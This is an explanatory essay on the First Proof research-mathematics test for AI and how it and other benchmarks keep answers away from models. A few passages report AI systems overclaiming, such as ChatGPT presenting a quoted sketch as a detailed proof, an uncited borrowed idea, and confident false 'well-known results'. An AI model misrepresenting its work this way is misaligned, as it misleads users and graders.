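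Spielman proved the lemma earlier than the project's publicity suggests, while working on a 2015 paper with Yin Tat Lee and Richard Peng about solving large systems of linear equations. They left it out because the main results didn't need it, and it stayed unpublished for about a decade. A finished proof can therefore remain offline without much effort to hide it. The delay also gave other people plenty of time to find and publish the same result, so a search for earlier answers was especially worthwhile here.

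### Are the questions typical of current research?

Abouzaid and colleagues say they drew the questions from the "true distribution" of what mathematicians are "currently working on". This claim is partly right but too strong. If it were literally true, the share of questions an AI system solved would estimate the share of current research questions it could solve.

Unlike olympiad problems, the questions are real ones that somebody wanted answered before there was any test, for reasons that had nothing to do with AI. Nelson's lemma, for example, belongs to a family of results that help number theorists turn problems about one kind of object into problems about another.

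The authors chose the questions deliberately rather than taking a random sample. Abouzaid told Scientific American that they wanted problems whose solutions needed some originality, not just a combination of standard techniques. Many lemmas in real papers need only standard techniques, so this preference probably made the set harder than a random selection of lemmas would have been.

The five-page limit has the opposite effect. It excludes long proofs, including those of most main theorems, and every question that nobody has answered yet. Mathematicians spend much of their time on those unanswered questions. A First Proof score might therefore overstate how well a system handles research as a whole, even while understating how well it handles routine lemmas.

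The one-page limit on statements also makes it hard to include questions about new concepts, where a model's training should help it least. A question about a concept that its author invented last month might need ten pages of explanation first. Hairer's and Blumberg's questions can be short because their background is already in the literature, where a model can learn it. Hairer's mentions the "Φ⁴₃ measure", an object from quantum field theory, without defining it, and Blumberg's leaves the solver to supply the main definition.

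For their questions, Hairer simplified his result and Nelson used a less precise version of his lemma. Abouzaid's solution includes details that a research paper would normally leave out. These choices are reasonable for a test, but they make the questions tidier than the ones mathematicians meet in their work. Question 6 also does not quite fit the description "currently working on", since Spielman had finished with it about ten years earlier.

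The contributors were also a narrow group. All ten belonged to the team, and eight worked in the United States. The nine fields are varied but leave out some areas, such as mathematical logic. In choosing the second batch, the organisers tried to balance fields, locations and difficulty.

Abouzaid told The Star that the team started with "things that we care about" and tried to find questions about them that it could test.

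The organisers had good reason not to call the set a benchmark. Ten questions, even if drawn at random, are too few to measure precisely how well a system would do on research as a whole. If a system solved two of them, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would run from about 3% to 56%.

Another way to get a fairer sample is to choose questions at random. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) does this with OpenConjecture, a collection of conjectures by human mathematicians. This avoids the suspicion that somebody picked the questions to support a particular conclusion. But a conjecture's author hasn't proved it, so a grader may have no human proof to compare with the machine's answer, and a system that fails may have been trying to prove something false.

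## What did encrypting the answers for a week protect?

On 4 and 5 February 2026, the First Proof team ran its last trials of the ten questions on two chatbots. On the 5th, it also encrypted its solutions, uploaded the encrypted files to the project's website and published the questions. It released the readable solutions at 11:59 pm Pacific Time on 13 February.

Abouzaid and colleagues had promised the answers "about a week" after the questions, but the wait was a little over eight days. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), who was not on the team, was already discussing the experiment on social media at 10:14 pm Pacific Time on the 5th, so solvers had at least eight days, one hour and 45 minutes.

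Posting an encrypted copy in advance can let outsiders check later that the authors had the answers at the start and didn't change them. Tao described this as reviving an "archaic practice" from the era of Carl Friedrich Gauss, who was working around 1800. The team didn't need encryption to keep the answers from AI systems for a week, since it could have left the files on its members' own computers and posted them on the 13th.

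### Hiding and binding

Cryptographers call this a commitment. The author computes a meaningless-looking value from a message and publishes that value on a known date. Later the author publishes the message, along with a key or whatever else is needed for checking, and anyone can confirm that the message matches the earlier value.

A good commitment is both hiding and binding. Hiding means that nobody can work out the message from the published value before the author reveals it. Binding means that the author can't later reveal a different message that matches the same value.

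Galileo used a crude version in 1610, when he sent out a string of jumbled letters, 37 in all, that could be rearranged into a Latin sentence announcing that he had seen the highest planet, Saturn, in triple form. He had mistaken its rings for two companions. Johannes Kepler rearranged the letters into a different Latin sentence, about twin children of Mars, and concluded that Galileo had found two moons there. The jumble hid the discovery fairly well but wasn't binding. If Galileo had later found moons around Mars, he could have claimed to have announced them in 1610.

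Hiding the answers kept the First Proof test meaningful, and binding the question writers to their answers protected the people who took it. Suppose a question writer had encrypted a flawed proof that the answer to a yes-or-no question was yes, and an AI system then found a correct proof that it was no. If the encrypted files weren't binding, the writer could have secretly changed the answer to no and marked the system's answer as nothing new.

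How well encryption protects a file depends on the key as well as the method. A password of eight random lower-case letters has about 209 billion possibilities, which a machine trying a billion a second could exhaust in three and a half minutes. With 20 random letters, the same machine would need more than 600 billion years. An encrypted file on a public website is therefore slightly riskier than a file that never leaves a laptop, but a sensible key makes the extra risk negligible.

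### Why encryption alone may not bind

The simplest example is a one-time pad for a single bit, where 1 means "yes" and 0 means "no". The author flips a coin to choose a key, also 0 or 1, then publishes 0 if the key matches the answer and 1 if it differs.

Suppose the author publishes 1. Everyone then knows that the key and the answer differ, but not which is which.

| Published bit | Key the author reveals later | Answer |
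|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 (yes) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 (no) |

This encryption hides the answer perfectly. The coin was equally likely to land either way, so a person who sees the published bit learns nothing about the answer, however much computing power they have. But the encryption doesn't bind the author to that answer. An author who began with "yes" and a key of 0 can wait eight days, say that the key was 1, and claim to have known all along that the answer was "no".

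A one-time pad for a longer message has the same weakness. Its key is as long as the message, and for every other text of that length, some key decrypts the published file into that text. An author could replace a whole five-page proof this way.

Ordinary encryption programs are harder to abuse because they use a short key, often 256 bits, for a file of any length. There are vastly more possible five-page texts than keys, so an author who has already published an encrypted proof has practically no hope of finding a second key that turns it into a different readable proof. With some widely used methods, a person can build one encrypted file that opens as two different documents under two different keys. But that person needs both documents at the start, so the trick wouldn't help an author steal a proof that an AI system found on 10 February.

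A published hash removes most of these worries. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, gives 64 characters, and changing one comma in the file gives a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash. Trial and error would take around 2¹²⁸ attempts, or about 10¹⁹ years at a trillion attempts a second. If the authors publish the hash of a solution on 5 February, anyone can compute the hash of the released file on the 13th and check whether it matches.

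Hashing the bare answer would make the commitment binding in the one-bit example, but it wouldn't hide the answer, because anyone could hash "yes" and "no" and see which one matched. The usual solution is to add a long random string to the answer before hashing it, then reveal both together. An outsider can't guess the string. An author who wants to switch from "yes" to "no" would have to find another string that gives the same hash, which is the same infeasible search as before.

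### What the posted files established

In describing the procedure, Abouzaid and colleagues don't name the encryption program or give a hash, so it is hard to say how binding the files were in the strict sense.

They also describe the website in two ways. In the introduction to their paper, they say that they "encrypted and posted" the answers there, but in the section on implementation they call the site a "private repository". The difference matters because a commitment works only if outsiders have a copy of the committed value from the start. The authors controlled the site, so if nobody else could download the encrypted files, they could have replaced the files, however good the encryption was. They could have avoided this problem with almost no effort by printing ten hashes in the paper, which had a dated public version from the first day.

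The March version of the paper states that its printed solutions are identical to the ones the team encrypted on 5 February. Only a reader who saved the encrypted files in February and has the key can check this.

Their word can probably be trusted. Touching up their answers would have risked the reputations of all eleven for very little gain, and one of the solutions is hard to explain if they did it. In the trials of 4 and 5 February, a chatbot answered Kolda's question with a faster method than hers, using an idea she hadn't seen but says was obvious in hindsight. The solution she released on the 13th was still the slower one, and she published a comment saying that the chatbot's was better.

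The encrypted files give sceptics some evidence that the team hadn't posted ten open questions and waited for other people to solve them. But even a perfect commitment would show only that a particular text existed on 5 February. It wouldn't show that the proof was correct, that the author had found it without AI, or that nobody else had found it first. For Question 1 there is older evidence that the author, Hairer, knew the answer, because he had put a very short sketch of the proof on his homepage some time before. Publishing a sketch like this helps establish priority but makes the answer less secret.

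### Why the answers had to stay off the web

In *Mathematicians launch First Proof, a first-of-its-kind math exam for AI* (Howlett, 2026), the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said, "These are brand-new problems that cannot be found in any LLM's training data." If that was true on 5 February, it would have stayed true for most systems that week even if the authors had posted their solutions unencrypted, because eight days is too short to train a new model on them.

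Web search was the more immediate danger. The team allowed AI systems "unfettered access" to outside resources, including internet searches. If Spielman's solution to Question 6 had been readable on the project's website, a system could have searched for "ε-light", opened the page and rewritten the proof within a minute or two. Publishing the questions made such a search easier, because the solution would have contained the same unusual terms.

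The team could have banned searching instead, but it wanted the systems to work as a mathematician would, and its standard for a solution practically required looking things up. Solutions were supposed to cite peer-reviewed articles or preprints with "precise statement numbers", according to the project's FAQ, as quoted in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026). A model working from memory can easily get a theorem's number wrong or invent the theorem.

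The team also could not have enforced a ban, because outsiders ran the systems on their own machines and accounts. Even in its own trials, the team relied on instructions rather than disconnecting the models from the internet. One of its two prompts warned that the answer "might not appear on the internet". The other, which it labelled "Internet Discouraged", told the model not to search the web and to reason through the problem instead.

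Searching may not always have helped in the trials, though two questions are far too few to show that it makes systems worse. The best answer to Question 9, which Kileel judged essentially correct, came from a run with the no-search prompt. The only attempt at the general case of Question 4 also came from a run with that prompt, but it failed.

### What the window could not stop

Encryption protected only the authors' own proofs. Anyone else could prove one of the lemmas and post the result, and a system with web access could then find it.

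Tao thought that experts in the right fields, using AI tools, could presumably solve a fair fraction of the questions. Eight days isn't long for some of them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that at least a couple of the problems had been open for years before the authors solved them, and Weinberger had listed Question 7 as an open problem in a 2023 book. But even a partial proof of one question, if it had the right main idea, could be a big help to an AI system that found it.

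The team encouraged people to post their results before the release, ideally with a full transcript of their exchanges with the AI. This suited an experiment meant to collect ideas about prompting and grading, but it worked against keeping answers off the web.

Some people took up the invitation quickly. Althofer and Wolz (2026), who describe themselves as two retirees, kept a daily web diary from 10 to 13 February, *Diary on the "First Proof" Competition*. They played several AI systems off against each other and found most of the answers not fully satisfying. *Lean 4 Formal Verification of 8/10 #1stProof Problems* (2026) was published on 13 February, the last day of the window. It offers solutions to all ten questions, produced by people and AI together, and its title describes eight of them as verified in Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically.

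So a system run on 6 February didn't face quite the same test as the same system run on the evening of the 13th. A search for a question's wording would probably have found little on the 6th, but a week later it might have found several attempts at an answer. Those attempts could have helped the system, or harmed it if it adopted a confidently written but wrong proof and gave up on a better approach of its own. To rule out either effect, a tester would need to know when the system ran and which pages it opened.

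The organisers didn't enforce any rules in February about sharing attempts before the deadline. They could at least have asked solvers to keep their attempts private until then and post only a hash of each one. Solvers could then have proved that they finished in time without revealing their attempts to other people's systems.

Google DeepMind did something similar by email. It had run a research agent called Aletheia on the ten questions, but for internal permissions reasons it couldn't publish the results before the organisers released their answers. At 11:07 pm Pacific Time on 13 February, 52 minutes before the deadline, it sent its solutions privately to the First Proof authors, along with a first estimate of which were correct. It made the solutions public on 18 February, four days after OpenAI posted its own. Abouzaid confirmed in the same online thread that DeepMind's solutions had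 existed before the deadline.

This is good evidence that Aletheia didn't copy the official solutions, although it depends on Abouzaid's word, which a public hash would have made unnecessary. Feng and colleagues had also tested two versions of the agent, but they mislabelled a file and left one version's answer to Question 10 out of the email, so they had to add it later. The email did include the other version's answer, and the experts they consulted judged both answers correct, so the mistake doesn't change the number of problems solved.

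The email can't show where Aletheia's ideas came from during the preceding eight days. A timestamp just before the deadline rules out copying from the authors' release, but not from something a stranger posted on 11 February. An earlier timestamp, such as the evening of 5 February, would be better evidence because hardly anyone else would have had time to post a complete proof by then.

### Questions that work only once

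Abouzaid and colleagues acknowledged that, once published, the questions "cannot be reused in the future, but they can be examined by everyone." Since 13 February, any system with web search has been able to look up all ten solutions. The team also added the solutions to its paper in March, so a model with a later training cutoff may have learned them without searching.

This makes progress difficult to measure. If a newer model solves eight of the February questions, nobody can tell how much of the improvement comes from better mathematics and how much from having read the answers. If it solves eight questions from a fresh set, that set might be easier. Testers can partly solve this problem by running an old model and a new one on the same fresh questions, as long as the old model is still available and neither can find the answers online.

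In return, anyone could check whether the questions were fair. The experts who assessed Aletheia's answers pointed out that the wording of Question 5 was ambiguous. One version of the agent had used an older meaning of "slice filtration", and the reviewers classed its answer as a misinterpretation without checking the rest of the mathematics. Because the question is public, readers can judge whether the agent or the wording was more to blame, rather than seeing only a failed attempt.

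Making the questions public also let many more people look for earlier answers and allowed anyone to take part, including two retirees with a few chatbot subscriptions. A private set of questions can last longer, but outsiders have to take the holder's word that the questions are sound and that no AI company has seen them.

An organiser can get much of the benefit of both secret and public questions by testing before publishing. According to the First Proof Project's *Third Batch* (2026) page, the organisers planned to publish the third batch's problems and human solutions together, after they had finished testing. The questions still work only once and everyone can still examine them, but no solver has a week in which to find another solver's attempt.

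## How do other research-level tests keep answers from the models?

The First Proof team needed to keep its answers secret for only eight days because it did not plan to reuse the questions. Makers of larger tests usually want to run the same questions on every new model for a year or more, so they need another way to keep the answers from the models.

### FrontierMath: private questions, short answers

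FrontierMath, the best-known private test, comes from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. Mathematicians wrote the problems for the test, and only twelve are public. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) gives a total of 338 problems, with 295 in Tiers 1–3 and 43 harder ones in Tier 4.

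The model can run code while it works on a problem, then submits a short Python function that returns its answer, often a whole number or a formula. A program compares this with the stored answer, so Epoch can test a new model without paying a mathematician to grade it. As with the AIME, a right answer doesn't guarantee a valid argument. Another drawback, according to Abouzaid and colleagues, is that questions a program can mark are also convenient for reinforcement learning. A company that had the problems and answers could train on them directly.

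OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has most of its answers. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems for it didn't know that OpenAI was paying. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. Epoch was holding back the solutions to 50 problems so that it could run independent tests, but OpenAI could see all the other solutions and all the questions. Epoch may test any company's model, but it can't share the commissioned problems with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.

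Epoch also needed permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but got an answer only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model, which set a record on the test. Epoch has since said it should have been more open with its contributors.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said in a comment on the LessWrong forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that Epoch and OpenAI had a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on the problems. Outsiders can't check a verbal agreement. In The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed OpenAI's reported score but couldn't vouch for it until Epoch had tested the model on held-out problems.

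Epoch has since published some of these comparisons. When Epoch AI published *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and 28 of the 48 in Tier 4. If OpenAI had trained on those solutions, its models should do better on those problems than on the rest. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems OpenAI had solutions for and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had solutions for and 55% of the others. Epoch didn't find either difference statistically significant. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems in at least one run, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of those were held out.

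The Tier 4 comparison is the better check, because Epoch withheld both the questions and the solutions of those 20 problems from OpenAI. In Tiers 1–3, OpenAI had the held-out questions but not the solutions, so it could in principle have hired mathematicians to solve them, though there is no sign that it did.

A competitor without OpenAI's access has scored higher than OpenAI, which is stronger evidence that the scores don't depend on that access. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the revised Tier 4, against about 75% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% on Tier 4 as recently as early 2026.

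In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4, or 40 of its 41 private problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98% and calls the tier saturated. The model missed only one problem, so the tier can no longer show whether a newer model is better, however well Epoch guards the answers.

Keeping problems private can also delay the discovery of errors. In its June 2026 revision, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12 more, so 42% of the original 350 had contained errors. Mathematicians would probably have found many of these sooner if they could have read the problems. After the First Proof team published its questions, reviewers spotted the ambiguity in Question 5 within weeks.

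### IMProofBench: private questions, full proofs

Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) also keep the problems in *IMProofBench* private, but they ask for proofs. The current version has 77 problems from 44 mathematicians. Another specialist and a member of the core team review each problem before it goes into the test.

Many of the problems come with follow-up questions that a program can mark. One problem, for example, asks for a formula for the number of "stable graphs" of genus g with exactly three edges, and the follow-ups ask for the number when g is 3, 8 and 10,000. GPT-5.4 scored 75% on the follow-ups, but it gave complete proofs for only an estimated 49% of the problems. The two figures don't cover exactly the same problems, so the size of the gap is approximate. On problems scored both ways, the correlation between the two scores was 0.51, so short answers are a useful but fairly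 rough guide to whether a model can prove something.

The person who wrote a problem grades the proofs from 0 to 3, without knowing which model produced them. Grading takes an expert because the mistakes are easy to miss. Schmitt and colleagues found that a wrong proof often contained just one false claim or extra assumption, which made the problem much easier and was stated confidently as a "well-known result". Sometimes several models used the same wrong shortcut, so comparing their answers would have made the mistake look more credible.

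Experts also disagree with each other. When the team had different people grade the same answers, the scores matched 56.2% of the time and were within a point of each other 89.6% of the time.

A bigger difficulty is that the graders have other work to do. Authors had graded only 39 of GPT-5.4's answers, so the team used a statistical model to estimate its scores on the rest of the 62 problems in the ranking. The model estimates each problem's difficulty and each AI system's ability from the existing grades. The estimates for the leading systems have a standard error of about seven percentage points, so GPT-5.4's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 46%, could easily be luck.

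A question can be private even if its answer has been published. The problems range from hard oral-exam questions for graduate students to 23 open research questions, and the answer to an exam question may well be in a book or a set of lecture notes, which the models can search for on the web. In one experiment on the short-answer questions, search raised GPT-5's score from 51.9% to 60.3% when it had no code tool. That doesn't prove contamination, since the model may have looked up a standard theorem and done the rest itself. First Proof has a stricter rule, which is that the answer must never have appeared in public.

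The team encourages authors to retire a problem when a new paper makes it easier. It also keeps adding problems, which makes scores hard to compare over time. An earlier version of *IMProofBench* had 39 problems, and the best model, GPT-5, solved 22% of them. The rise to 49% reflects better models, but also a different set of problems. (The same team later built a system in which several models consult each other, which Scientific American describes as the top scorer in First Proof's second batch.)

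### RealMath: papers newer than the model

A test maker can avoid the need for secrecy by using results that appeared after a model's training cutoff. *RealMath* (Zhang, Petrui and colleagues, 2025) automates this with software that downloads new mathematics papers and an AI model that picks out theorems with a single exact answer and turns them into questions. The tested model gets each question along with all the text that precedes the theorem in the paper. Another step removes questions that are too easy or whose answer is already in that text, since authors often announce their main result in the introduction.

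The team got 633 questions from more than 9,000 papers and estimated it could add over 70 a month. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, answered 49.1% correctly.

The filters remove most theorems. In one batch of about 4,000 papers, the software found 14,747 theorems and kept 280 questions, less than 2%. It rejects inequalities and existence statements because neither has a single answer to compare with. Spielman's question about ε-light sets would be rejected for both reasons. Almost all the difficulty of a theorem like that is in the proof, which RealMath doesn't assess.

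Automatic conversion can also change a theorem. The paper's introduction gives the example of a theorem that counts certain orderings of the numbers from 1 to n. No three entries, adjacent or not, may increase from left to right. The first and last entries must add up to n + 1, as must the second and second-last, and so on. The ordering must also be "shallow", a further technical condition. For even n, the theorem says there are n²/4 + 1 such orderings.

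The question made from this theorem leaves out the word "shallow", which changes the answer. When n is 4, the formula gives 5, but six orderings meet the other conditions: 2143, 2413, 3142, 3412, 4231 and 4321. The theorem excludes 3412, which isn't shallow. A model that counted correctly would get no credit unless it guessed the missing condition from the rest of the paper. The team did check all the questions by hand and threw out about 6%.

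The protection against contamination works only if testers keep replacing the questions. The published set of 633 questions draws on papers from December 2024 to March 2025 and on papers from 2022, which the models could have trained on. The o3 score therefore includes results the model may have seen, but testers could measure its performance on unseen results by using only the newer papers.

Zhang, Petrui and colleagues used the two periods to look for contamination in three older models, and found that all three did better on the 2025 papers than on the 2022 ones. If the models had mostly been recalling answers, they should have done better on the 2022 papers. The team thinks they did better on the 2025 papers because they had trained on a lot of mathematics from just before their cutoffs, and so were more familiar with the topics of recent papers. Either way, memorised answers don't seem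 to have raised the scores much, though the test would miss a small effect if the 2025 questions were easier.

A system with web search can open the paper a question came from, and a theorem in a recent paper may also follow from an older one. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, which surveys several tests of this kind, mentions a check of 20 questions from a similar test, arXivMath. Even after filtering, 30% of them were potentially answerable from earlier work that the source papers cited.

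According to Schmitt and colleagues, nobody maintains RealMath now. Other groups have taken up the idea. For example, He, Yu and colleagues write multiple-choice questions from recent papers for *LiveMathematicianBench*.

### Problems with no known answer

A model can't copy an answer that nobody has found, but it is hard to know that nobody has found it. Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of questions, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists them on a website that marks each as open or solved. "Open" meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president, Kevin Weil, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems, as SiliconANGLE (2026) recounts. The model had instead found solutions that were already in the literature.

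In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom turned the better-known problems into a formal test. Bloom chose the 68 conjectures he thought hardest and most interesting from the 652 problems still open in August 2026. Many mathematicians had worked on most of the 68, so a forgotten solution is much less likely than it was for the obscure problems of 2025.

There is no stored answer to compare with, so the model has to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a proof-checking program. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access, only an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier.

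A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%, in the first run. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none. Astra also disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1931, but this cost $405, which was too much to count towards the score. In further attempts with looser limits, which brought the total bill to over $220,000, Astra solved five of the 68 at least once.

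These scores probably understate how much mathematics the models can do, because translating a proof into Lean can be harder than finding it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an earlier Erdős problem that an OpenAI model solved in 18 pages. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to include a proof of a deep theorem that the 18-page version could cite.

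Epoch thinks contamination is still possible even with open problems. No complete solution has been published, but most of one may have been. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem can be solved by a small change in a known method that people had overlooked. In that case the model's training data contained nearly everything needed to solve it, and experts may take a long time to decide how much of the solution is new. First Proof questions that resemble a published result present the same difficulty.

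Astra solved one of the two conjectures in all six of its attempts and the other in all four. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought that each set of proofs contained three distinct arguments. This is some evidence that Astra was not reciting one half-remembered proof of each conjecture, although all the arguments could still draw on published ideas.

Once somebody publishes a solution, ordinary contamination is possible again, because new models may train on it. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of its 68 problems as solved, many of them in a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI that month. The models Epoch had evaluated by then all had training cutoffs of June 2026 or earlier, before any of the solutions were published, so this contamination did not affect their scores.

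For later models, Epoch plans to drop the problems that had solutions before the cutoff and compare all models on what remains. This is fair but shrinks the test. If a new model's cutoff came after all 17 solutions, only 51 conjectures would be left, and Astra's official score on those is zero, because both of its successes are among the 17. The remaining problems are also likely to be the harder ones. After a few rounds, researchers might learn very little from the test about any model that can't solve the hardest problems in mathematics.

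Bloom's choices are also personal and favour topics that he and Erdős liked. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, published in October 2026, researchers tried to avoid this bias by sampling at random. They took conjectures from papers posted mostly since February 2026, used AI models to remove any that had already been settled, and drew one conjecture from each of 200 random papers. They gave each conjecture to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, then gave the ones it failed on to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, and the ones that model also failed on to GPT-6 Astra Pro.

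The models claimed to settle 125 of the 200, with 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. In 84% of these cases, a fresh copy of the same model judged the argument correct. No expert checked the arguments, and a model may well miss the kinds of errors it tends to make.

At least nine of the proofs concerned conjectures that were no longer open because a later preprint had settled them. The models could find these preprints because they had web search in the first round, though three of the nine proofs used an independent argument. The researchers turned search off for the later rounds after seeing that some answers read more like a literature review than an attempt at the problem.

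Other conjectures were open only because of how their authors had worded them. One model refuted a conjecture with a graph that had a single vertex, a case the authors had almost certainly meant to exclude. In the first two rounds, an AI reviewer judged that a specialist would have routinely tried about 60% of the counterexamples that passed the correctness check. Before publishing a conjecture, a mathematician may have spent years trying to prove it or may not have tried at all.

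The 125 out of 200 here and the 2 out of 68 on FrontierMath Erdős therefore can't be compared directly, and they don't show that AI can settle most open questions except the famous ones. The 125 are claims that only an AI model has reviewed, about problems of unknown difficulty, while the 2 are proofs checked in Lean, about problems that many people have failed to solve. First Proof avoids both kinds of problem because an author has already solved each question.

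### First Proof beside the other tests

The First Proof row describes the batch of February 2026.

| Test | Source of problems | Who knows the answers | Questions public? | Form of answer | Grader | Reusable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school textbook level) | Word problems written for the test | Anyone with web access | Yes | Number | Program | Yes, but answers have leaked into training data |
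| International Mathematical Olympiad | Proposals from participating countries | Organisers, then everyone after the exam | After the exam | Proof | Human judges | No |
| First Proof | Authors' unpublished research | Authors and their collaborators, until 13 February | Yes, from 5 February | Mostly proofs | Experts, with no formal scheme | No |
| FrontierMath | Written for the test by mathematicians | Problem authors and Epoch AI; OpenAI for most | 12 of 338 | Number, formula or similar | Program | Yes, while private and not saturated |
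| IMProofBench | Mathematicians' exam-style and research questions | Problem authors, except for open questions | No, apart from samples | Proof, often with short follow-ups | Problem's author; program for follow-ups | Yes, until an author retires the problem |
| RealMath | Theorems in recent papers | Anyone who reads the paper | Yes | Exact number or formula | Automatic comparison | Only by adding newer papers |
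| FrontierMath Erdős | Open problems that Erdős posed or studied | Nobody in August 2026; 17 solved by 29 October | Yes | Proof or disproof in Lean | Lean | Yes, but the usable set shrinks |
| OpenConjecture sample | Random conjectures from recent papers | Supposedly nobody | Yes | Written proof or counterexample | AI model | Only for conjectures still open |

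## Were any of the ten answers already within the models' reach?

First Proof depended on the ten answers being absent from the internet. The final trials, on 4 and 5 February, let the authors check this once more. Abouzaid and colleagues later published comments on the chatbots' performance on each question. Together, these comments and the authors' own solutions mention related online material for eight of the ten questions.

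### The trials of 4 and 5 February

The team tested GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think with its two prompts, only one of which allowed web searches. Both asked for a complete answer with the rigour and scholarship of a published paper. Mathematicians are supposed to cite the work they build on, so a model that did this reliably would show where its ideas came from.

Each attempt was one-shot. The authors judged only the answers to Questions 9 and 10 correct. Daniel Litt told Scientific American that he had expected two or three clearly correct solutions from public models.

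The authors tested four combinations of two models and two prompts, and their comments deal mainly with the best answers they got. Two out of ten is therefore probably better than a user could have expected from a single attempt at each question. For example, some of the other answers to Question 9 included the claim that the equations Kileel had asked for don't exist.

Scientific American also reported that the AIs could produce confident proofs for every problem, but ChatGPT wrote that it couldn't answer Question 6, Spielman's question about light sets. It offered only the upper bound of 1/2 on the constant, which is the easy part. Gemini gave a purported proof, but it became very vague where the hard work should have started, and Spielman thought it unlikely that anyone could repair it.

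### The two correct answers

Question 9 is about large arrays of numbers divided into blocks, with each block multiplied by an unknown factor. Four indices give a block's position. Kileel asked whether a fixed set of polynomial equations can detect when every factor is a product of four numbers, one for each index.

For example, in a two-by-two table with top row 2, 3 and bottom row 4, 6, each entry is a row number (1 or 2) times a column number (2 or 3). In any table built this way, the products of the two diagonals are equal (here, 2 × 6 = 3 × 4), so an equation can detect the pattern without finding the row and column numbers. If the 6 becomes a 7, the equation fails and no row and column numbers will work. The equations in Question 9 make a similar check using determinants of five-by-five grids.

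Kileel, D. Miao and G. Lerman had published the corresponding theorem for three indices in 2024. Kileel commented that a model that found and understood that paper would have a "warm-start" on the question. Scientific American went further, reporting that a proof "nearly identical to the ninth problem turned out to already exist". But the 2024 theorem covers a different case, and Kileel already knew about it as a co-author.

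The best AI answer used the same equations as Kileel's solution but gave a different proof that they work. Kileel picks out particular equations and uses them to determine the unknown factors in three steps. The AI answer uses an argument about symmetries, which Kileel found essentially correct but "somewhat fidgety". Although the answer was clearly not a copy of Kileel's solution, its choice of equations may still have come from the 2024 paper. That would have helped a lot, since Kileel describes the identity behind the equations as a key point to discover. This answer came from a run with the no-search prompt, so if the paper did help, it was probably through the training data.

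Question 10 was contaminated in a stranger way, because the material online was better than Kolda's own answer. Kolda had asked for an efficient way to solve a large system of equations that comes up when fitting a pattern to incomplete data. The standard approach repeatedly multiplies a huge matrix by a vector, so its speed depends mostly on how fast that multiplication is.

In Kolda's solution, each of the q observed data points has its own row of n numbers, and the method multiplies each row by r columns, which takes about q × n × r multiplications. But the q rows are copies of only n different rows. Fewer multiplications are needed if the method multiplies those n rows by the columns once, which takes n × n × r, then looks up the result for each data point and does r more for each one. If n is 100, r is 10 and q is 100,000, this reduces the total from 100 million multiplications to 1.1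 million. The step that multiplies in the other direction allows the same saving.

Kolda hadn't thought of this. Because chatbots are known for finding existing solutions, she searched the web for "subsampled kronecker product matvec" and found the main idea in *Fast Kronecker product kernel methods via generalized vec trick* (2016). A Kronecker product is a large matrix built from two small ones, and an older result, Roth's column lemma, lets a program multiply by it without writing it out. The 2016 paper extends this method to cases where the program needs only part of the matrix, as in Kolda's problem, where most of the data are missing.

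The idea had been published more than once. *Generalized vec trick for fast learning of pairwise kernel models* (2020) restates it as a theorem and credits it to Airola and Pahikkala. Kolda's general problem had also been published, in *Tensor Decomposition Meets RKHS* (2024). The AI answer's contribution was to combine the two, which Kolda and her co-author had not done.

The AI answer didn't cite the source of the idea, although the prompt had asked for scholarly standards. It also left out a transformation of the problem that Kolda's solution includes, but she didn't think the question required it. She planned to borrow from the AI answer and hoped to do a better job of giving credit. In March, Brust and Kolda (2026) published a fuller treatment of the problem in *Fast and Accurate CP-HIFI Tensor Decompositions*.

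### A sketch that didn't become a proof

Question 1 had the most obvious leak, since a short sketch of the proof was on Hairer's homepage. The problem involves a probability distribution over random functions in three dimensions. The question is whether adding the same smooth function to every one of them changes which events have probability zero. Hairer and Jacopo Peroni prove that it does, by describing an event that has probability one before the shift and zero after it.

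ChatGPT found the sketch, quoted it and presented it as a detailed proof. Hairer rejected this answer because mathematicians don't accept a result based on a rough sketch in an unpublished note. The answer he describes contains no attempt to complete the sketch, although Scientific American wrote that the models "failed to fill in the gaps".

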